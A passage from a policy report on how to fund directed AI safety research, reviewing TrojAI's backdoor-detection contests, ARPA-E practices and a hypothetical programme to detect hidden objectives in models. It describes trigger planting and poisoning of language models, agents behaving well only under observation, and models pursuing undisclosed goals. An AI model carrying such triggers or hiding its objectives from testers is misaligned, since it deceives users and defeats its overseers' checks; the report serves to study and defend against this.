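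| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on language models came from a test of only 12 models, so the detector's true error rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same calculation as for rare AI failures. The models were also small by current standards, since TrojAI's largest had 9 billion parameters.

One of the perfect scores came from an ingenious method, though, developed by a team at Purdue University. A language model has too many possible inputs to search them all for a trigger, so the team searched for the hidden response instead. If someone has trained a model to give a fixed reply to a trigger, the model tends to continue that reply with unusual confidence once it has the first word, so the detector tries every possible first word. Across 125 language models, it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It relies on the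 reply being fixed, and someone could instead train a model to misbehave more generally.

The test team checked how much the perfect scores depended on the choice of models. To qualify for the language-model round, an altered model had to respond to its triggers more than 95% of the time. The team ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker triggers. Results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. This matters because an attacker may be content with a trigger that works only occasionally. But weaker triggers made much less difference in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

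Detectors that worked on one set of models did not always work on similar ones either. The test team took entries from three rounds on image classifiers, held within about six months, and ran them on the models from the other rounds. Some that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's entries carried over better with each round. NIST's *Results* warns that scores on its leaderboard do not indicate a detector's general quality.

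Removing a trigger was harder than finding one. For this task, NIST multiplied two fractions:

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of normal performance kept

If a trigger worked 90% of the time before treatment and 30% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, the fidelity would be 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.63. One method reached at least 0.94 on image classifiers. The best entry for language models scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after treatment. Even the 0.52 overstated the entry's success, because clean models automatically received the maximum score on the first fraction. An entry named after NIST's own example code scored 0.45.

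### Whether precision helped outside the test

TrojAI's clear goal stayed the same for more than four years. Its teams were still looking for planted triggers even after the models had changed from image classifiers to chatbots, whereas Safeguarded AI had to rewrite its goal within about two years. But each TrojAI team had to do a lot of work to adapt its detectors to a new kind of model.

Precise scoring made the detectors' weaknesses quick to find, although it didn't make the detectors general. NIST had the detectors as working programs, so it could run old entries on new models and learn within days or weeks that a perfect score depended on strong triggers. XAI's researchers would have had to recruit new participants each time they checked whether an explanation still worked for another system or group of users.

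The scoring rules also excluded some useful work. DARPA and IARPA collaborated on a tool that helped a person examine a suspicious classifier. According to Turek, a person with this tool outperformed the automated systems of September 2020. But TrojAI ruled out human inspection because its goal was automatic detection, so this approach could not compete. The same collaboration found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit an altered model.

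A more basic problem was that NIST scored detectors on whether someone had altered a model, which is not quite the same as whether the model is dangerous. Unaltered models can pick up weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker might exploit such a weakness as they would a planted trigger, but a detector that reported it would be penalised for a false alarm.

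TrojAI's mix of altered and clean models was artificial too. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. When half the models are altered, as in TrojAI, nine out of ten warnings are correct. If only one in 1,000 is altered, a company that checks 10,000 models will get nine correct warnings and 999 false ones.

The programme also produced public datasets, which other researchers have used to develop new methods. In AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, the programme manager said the programme was affecting related science before it ended. There is less evidence of practical use. Reese and colleagues' discussion of commercial and government impact is mostly about threats and precautions, and doesn't name an organisation that relies on one of the detectors. They call large language models a "security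 crisis", and say that nobody can yet be sure they have removed a trigger completely.

The threat has also grown since TrojAI began. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in language models of very different sizes. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant triggers that no practical test will find, so perfect detection may be impossible.

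TrojAI's test team also briefly studied a danger closer to the main concern of AI safety funders. It tried to create simple game-playing agents that would learn for themselves to behave well under observation and badly once nobody could stop them. None did, although the team could easily train agents to do this deliberately. A contest about planted triggers could therefore provide examples of deceptive behaviour, but not evidence of how often it would arise on its own.

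### The limits of two cases

Several differences between XAI and TrojAI, besides their measures, could each explain why TrojAI's results are easier to judge. XAI studied people as well as machines, and people vary more. TrojAI lasted longer, and its independent test team ran the detectors itself, whereas XAI's developers ran their own user studies.

Most of the evidence also comes from people involved in the programmes. Turek managed XAI, and Reese managed TrojAI. Their accounts are more credible because they report failures as well as successes, but neither can show what the same researchers would have achieved with ordinary grants. Research on hidden triggers was just beginning in 2019 and has since become an established field, partly through work that IARPA did not fund.

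Both programmes also began before chatbots were in wide use. Frontier models may now behave differently when they are being tested, but there was no reason to expect this of the systems the programmes mostly studied. A safety programme's test team would also seldom know the right answer in advance.

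## Which programme practices carry over and which need redesign

Much of a programme director's job is to choose teams, pay them and get them to work together, which doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. Practices for managing people and money therefore carry over from health fairly well, but those that depend on a stable measure need redesign.

Most of the evidence on individual practices comes from ARPA-E, the US energy agency, which let researchers study its internal records. Energy projects have convenient measures, such as the cost of a battery, so this evidence may make milestones look easier to use than they would be in AI safety.

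### Directors who can overrule reviewers

ARPA-E's directors see outside reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) measured how often directors chose proposals that would not have been selected on score alone. It set each programme's cutoff at the number of projects the director had chosen. In a programme on car batteries, for example, the director chose nine of 74 proposals, so any proposal ranked tenth or lower fell below the cutoff. Of 165 completed projects, 55% had ranked below the cutoff. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) set the cutoff by budget instead and put the share at 49%, ranging from about 30% in some programmes to 91% in others.

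Directors gave the scores some weight. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, about two-fifths of the effect it would have had if they had ranked proposals by score alone. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" and those that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another disliked them.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on early signs of progress (publications, patent applications and commercial steps such as attracting private investment). But the study was too small to rule out a sizeable gap. For publications, the estimate favoured the high scorers by 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe what the rejected high scorers would have achieved. Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some of the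 companies ARPA-E funded.

This is reasonable evidence that directors can overrule reviewers without doing much harm, and an AI safety funder would lose little by letting them. Safety researchers in the TASTE study barely agreed about proposals, so an average of a few such scores is a weak guide to a proposal's quality. A director's judgement of single proposals may be no better, so the benefit is more likely to come from the mix of projects the director chooses. ARPA-E's directors said in interviews that they tried to cover several technical approaches, which is hard for reviewers who each see only a few proposals. A safety director could fund three different ways of detecting deception, whereas funding by rank might result in three versions of the most popular one.

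Azoulay and colleagues warn that the more freedom directors have, the more the results depend on their talent. AI safety is a small field, so a director will know many of the applicants. ARPA-E passes a proposal to another director when there is a conflict of interest, and a safety funder should do the same. It should also ask directors to write down why they overruled the reviewers, so that someone can check later whether overruling them helped.

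### Short terms and quick contracts

ARPA-E's programme directors serve for three years, so they have no long career at the agency to protect by making safe choices. Short terms also disrupt projects' leadership, and 70% of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found that these projects were no more likely than others to end early or finish badly, and were more likely to apply for a patent. Technical contractors who stay on when a director leaves may be part of the reason.

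Fixed terms for directors should therefore work in AI safety too, with one added precaution. Directors often go on to senior research posts, and in AI safety the next employer might be a company whose models the programme tests. A funder could ask directors not to join such a company for a year after they leave, though this would make directors harder to hire.

Fast contracting carries over almost unchanged. Wellcome Leap's master agreement settles legal terms in advance with the institutions in its network, which now number more than 100 and have over a million researchers. Speed matters more in AI safety because, by METR's current estimate, AI time horizons would grow by nearly 80% during a three-month delay.

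However, Leap's agreement only provides a team with money, and a safety team also needs a model to study. A safety funder would also need a standard agreement with each AI company that sets out what any team in the programme may do with that company's models. Otherwise every team would have to negotiate access separately, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did with its drug company, and a small university group would have far less to offer than the foundation did.

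### Milestones and who checks them

Each quarter, ARPA-E's directors rate every project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. Over the period the National Academies studied, 55% of these ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or dropped. The share whose milestones changed in any way is probably higher, because the records omit changes to a milestone's target or date. If a team meets its targets easily, the director may make the later ones harder.

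Programme directors treat milestones as provisional even when they have a stable measure. An AI safety programme can still agree on milestones with each team, but it should not set a target score for the third year on a test that may be useless by then. It is safer to define progress as a lead over the best existing method when the milestone falls due.

ARPA-E's system also has a weakness that would be worse in AI safety. The director who agrees a project's milestones also rates its progress, so easing a target could turn a red rating yellow without any improvement in the research. An outsider can at least check the cost of a battery in an energy project, but an AI safety funder needs a separate test team, as TrojAI had.

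Nobody has run the same programme with and without independent testing, so the evidence for it is the errors that test teams have caught, such as TrojAI detectors that scored perfectly only against strong triggers. That is enough to justify adopting the practice, but it will cost more than it does in health, because an AI safety test team has to keep writing new tests and keep them private, whereas a hospital laboratory can use the same blood test for years.

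### When to stop a project

ARPA-E ended few projects early. The National Academies count 25 out of 440, but elsewhere they give the number of completed projects as 234, so the share was between 6% and 11%. All but three of the 25 were rated red when they ended. Azoulay and colleagues likewise report that projects were far more likely to end early if they missed major milestones.

A red rating was often temporary, though. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 34% had a better rating in the next. If that pattern held, slightly more than half would have improved within six months. Some of these improvements may reflect easier milestones, but a funder who stopped every project at its first red rating would probably lose some good ones.

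*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff changed projects more in response to poor results than to strong ones. Projects they shortened or cut produced fewer early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. This suggests staff cut the weaker projects, although the cuts may also have disrupted the work.

The practice of ending projects early carries over to AI safety, but the funder should put the conditions in writing before work starts. A team that misses its target will be tempted to blame the test, and in AI safety the test may well be at fault. With clear conditions, everyone would at least know which failures are grounds for ending the project. The funder should also pay for a few months of winding down. Otherwise good researchers may avoid the programme for fear that their next phase will be cancelled, as happened at ARIA.

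### Questions that need more freedom

The best evidence against so much control comes from health. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses scientists rather than projects and lets them change direction freely. It appoints them for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and funds them for two more years if it doesn't renew their appointment. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project, and renewal depends much more on early results.

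Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI's scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. Both results are what you would expect if they were taking more risks.

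HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the groups. Some of the advantage may also come from HHMI's money and prestige. But the study fits a theory by Manso, one of its authors, that funders who want new ideas should tolerate early failure and reward long-run success. Under this theory, they should even promise not to stop a researcher after a bad start, although stopping might look sensible at the time. A directed programme instead stops work that starts badly.

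A programme director with quarterly reviews might well have stopped the work for which the geneticist Mario Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised him to drop his plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no good data in time, and it worked.

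In their paper on the ARPA model, Azoulay and colleagues argue that the director of a directed programme does most of the exploring, by trying several approaches and dropping those that fail. That works when the director knows roughly where to look. It works less well for questions on which nobody can set a sensible milestone, such as why neural networks generalise as they do, what it means to be a rational agent, or how a whole network works. HHMI's approach would suit these questions better. It would also suit researchers who look for kinds of AI failure that nobody has described yet, since they can't say in advance what they will find.

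For $50 million, the price of a typical Leap programme, a funder could give ten such researchers $1 million a year for five years. Choosing them would be harder than it is for HHMI, because AI safety is a young field and few people in it have long track records. The funder would also need to judge them by something other than citations, since a widely cited paper doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

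### A network of teams and an end date

Fuchs (2019), who also co-wrote the paper on the ARPA model, describes a DARPA manager as someone who connects separate communities and sets competing technologies against each other. There is some evidence that DARPA managers connect communities. Azoulay and colleagues report that MIT researchers with DARPA funding were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. DARPA may have picked researchers who were already more open to collaboration, but bringing teams together costs little and is probably useful.

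In AI safety, the most productive rivalry would be between teams that train models to deceive and teams that try to detect the deception. The director would have to keep the details of the next test from the detection teams, because they could otherwise tune their detectors to it.

Of these practices, the end date has the least evidence behind it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a firm deadline improves the research, though it may create urgency. ARPA-E extended its projects by half a year on average, and DARPA ends individual programmes but may fund work on the same problem for decades.

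AI safety funders will need some of that persistence. Hospitals can keep using a good blood test after the health programme's teams disband, but a lie detector for AI models may stop working on the next model, so somebody has to keep testing and repairing it. A fixed end date for the teams still makes sense because it lets the funder choose new people and a new goal. But the funder should set aside money for maintenance before the teams leave.

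### Learning from programmes that fail

Adam Russell worked at IARPA and DARPA for 11 years before he helped set up ARPA-H, the American health agency modelled on DARPA. He found plenty of opinions about what makes an ARPA succeed but little evidence. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Russell, 2023), he proposes treating these opinions as predictions and testing them. An agency would record how likely its managers thought each programme was to succeed, hold a post-mortem when it ended, and track how often programmes failed. If almost none failed, the agency might be taking too little risk.

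He gives, as a rule of thumb, the "unofficial consensus" that between 5% and 30% of an ARPA's programmes should succeed. At a 30% success rate, a funder would need seven independent programmes to have a 90% or better chance of at least one success, which would cost $350 million at Leap's usual price. At 5%, it would need 45 programmes and $2.25 billion. A charity that tries a single directed programme in AI safety should therefore expect it to fail, and should decide beforehand what it hopes to learn from the failure.

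Recording predictions takes little effort and can reveal a lot. Suppose a director gives each of 12 projects a 70% chance of meeting its main milestone, and only four do. If the forecasts were right and the projects independent, the chance of four or fewer successes would be about 1%. The director was probably overconfident, or a single problem affected many projects at once, such as a new model that made several methods obsolete.

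To tell why a project failed, a safety programme should ask for separate forecasts of whether the method will work, whether its goal will still matter when the work is finished, and whether any company will use it. A count of failures would group ARIA's cancelled £18 million award, which AI progress had overtaken, with projects whose methods didn't work.

Russell also worries that agencies protect their reputations by choosing problems with ready solutions. AI safety funders face the same temptation, because AI agents can now make rapid progress on any failure that has a good benchmark. A director could fill a report with such successes while avoiding the harder problems that justified the programme.

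Agencies have avoided this kind of record-keeping partly because critics can use the records against them. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that the National Academies' committee nevertheless advised ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including those it had ended. A charity has less excuse for not doing so. Governments struggle to defend spending taxpayers' money on failures, and Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* reports that Leap's founders think philanthropy faces fewer such restraints.

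### Whether funders start too many directed programmes

Two former DARPA managers complain in *No, We Don’t Need Another ARPA* (Paschkewitz and Patt, 2023) that America is creating "ARPAs for everything". They still think that focused goals can produce excellent research, but they argue that the country's main problem is getting people to adopt inventions, and that another agency for producing inventions won't solve it.

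They prefer the example of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor. In the 1920s and 1930s it ran wind tunnels and published its results as blueprints and data tables that aircraft engineers could use directly. It didn't finance the manufacturers or try to steer the market. They also admire SEMATECH, a consortium in which American chip companies solved shared manufacturing problems.

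SEMATECH is an awkward example for the essay's argument. In *A Focus on Diffusion Capacity*, a set of replies to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the head of Speculative Technologies says that DARPA spearheaded SEMATECH. Speculative Technologies is a private version of an ARPA, so its head has an interest in the matter. Azoulay and colleagues describe a smaller role, in which DARPA channelled $100 million a year in federal money to a venture that 14 companies had formed. On either account, a goal-directed agency helped to spread technology as well as invent it.

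The objection still applies to AI safety, because a detector protects nobody if no company uses it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a programme has far fewer people to persuade than an energy agency does, but each company is free to refuse. ARPA-E gives its teams advisers on how to reach the market. In the National Academies' case studies, small young companies found the advice useful and experienced ones did not. A safety programme would get more from having an engineer at an AI company try each method early and explain what would stop the company from using it than from market advisers.

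Funders could also follow the aeronautics committee by building the equivalent of a wind tunnel, a large collection of models with known faults that any researcher could use to test a method. TrojAI produced something like this for hidden triggers. Such a collection may be more useful than another detector, and a directed programme is a reasonable way to build it.

### An illustration: finding hidden objectives for $50 million

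Suppose a charity decides to spend $50 million over 36 months on detecting hidden objectives, which are undisclosed goals that a model pursues and its developers did not intend. The programme and its figures are invented to show how the redesigned practices would work together.

Eight research teams get $1 million a year each, or $24 million in all. A separate test team gets $10 million, which the director can't reduce. Computing power takes $8 million and the director's office $3 million. The remaining $5 million is for teams that join later and for winding down those that leave.

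Before announcing the programme, the charity signs access agreements with at least two AI companies. The agreements allow the test team to fine-tune each company's newest public model, the research teams to record its activations, and everyone to publish unfavourable results after a fixed delay. The charity signs them first because rejecting poor terms would be much harder with eight teams waiting to start. The teams also run their detectors on an open-weight model from the first month, so that if a company later withdraws, the programme can continue with that model and have earlier results for comparison.

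The test team trains some copies of a model to pursue a hidden objective, such as steering users towards one company's products. It gives other copies a similar amount of harmless training. A detector has to tell the two groups apart, and a research team meets its milestone if its detector does this clearly better than the best existing method on the newest model the programme can use.

The test has to be large enough to show such a lead. Suppose questioning the model catches 40% of hidden objectives and a new detector catches 60%. The formula used earlier for stillbirths gives about 94 altered copies for each method, but both methods can examine the same copies, so about 100 are enough in total. The test team also needs about 100 harmless copies. If a detector wrongly flags only one of them, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. Copies of one model resemble each other, so the test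 team should include several models and many kinds of objective.

Every six months, the test team moves to the newest model, writes harder cases and measures the best existing method again. At METR's current estimate, time horizons would grow about threefold between resets. The table lists each part of this design, the health programme milestone it would replace, and how a team could still game that part.

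| Part of the design | Health-style milestone it replaces | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreements, with an open-weight fallback | Recruit 1,000 patients by month 12 | Find reasons to stay on the older open-weight model, where its detector does better |
| Separate test team with its own budget | Report the results of your own trial by month 24 | Detect traces of the test team's training methods instead of the hidden objective |
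| Clear lead over the best existing method on the newest model | Develop a blood test that is 80% accurate | Make sure that the rival method performs badly |
| Reset every six months | Meet the same target at month 36 | Hold back an improvement so that the next target is easier |
| Written conditions for stopping | Pass a halfway check on whether the trial can still succeed | Blame the test for a poor result |

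The design can make most of these tricks harder. Results on the open-weight model count towards a milestone only if the companies have withdrawn access. The harmless training makes it harder to spot an altered copy from traces of training alone. The test team runs the rival method itself and puts as much effort into making it work well as the research team put into its own method.

It is harder to prevent teams from holding back improvements. If a team's detector becomes the best existing method, the team's next milestone becomes more difficult because it has to beat its own detector. The director can reduce this problem by comparing each team only with methods from outside that team, and by paying a team a bonus when another team builds on its work.

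A team leaves the programme, with three months' pay, if it fails to show a clear lead at two resets in a row. The rule requires two failures because a detector with a real advantage of 20 percentage points would still have about a 20% chance of failing once through bad luck, but only about a 4% chance of failing twice in a row. A useless detector would also appear to have a clear lead in about 2.5% of tests through good luck. With eight teams running six tests each, the programme could expect about one false success in 48 tests even if no detector worked, so a lead should count as a success only if it appears twice.

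The whole programme stops at month 18 if no detector has kept its lead on a model its team had never seen. It also stops if both companies withdraw access and the best open-weight model is more than a year behind. The director can ask for an exception, but the charity must publish its reasons if it grants one. Before each reset, the director records how likely each team is to succeed.

The remaining difficulty is that a team that blames the test will sometimes be right. The test team therefore investigates each harmless copy that a detector flags before recording a false alarm. The original model, which the public is already using, may have had a hidden objective that nobody planted. In that case, the detector has found what the charity was paying for.
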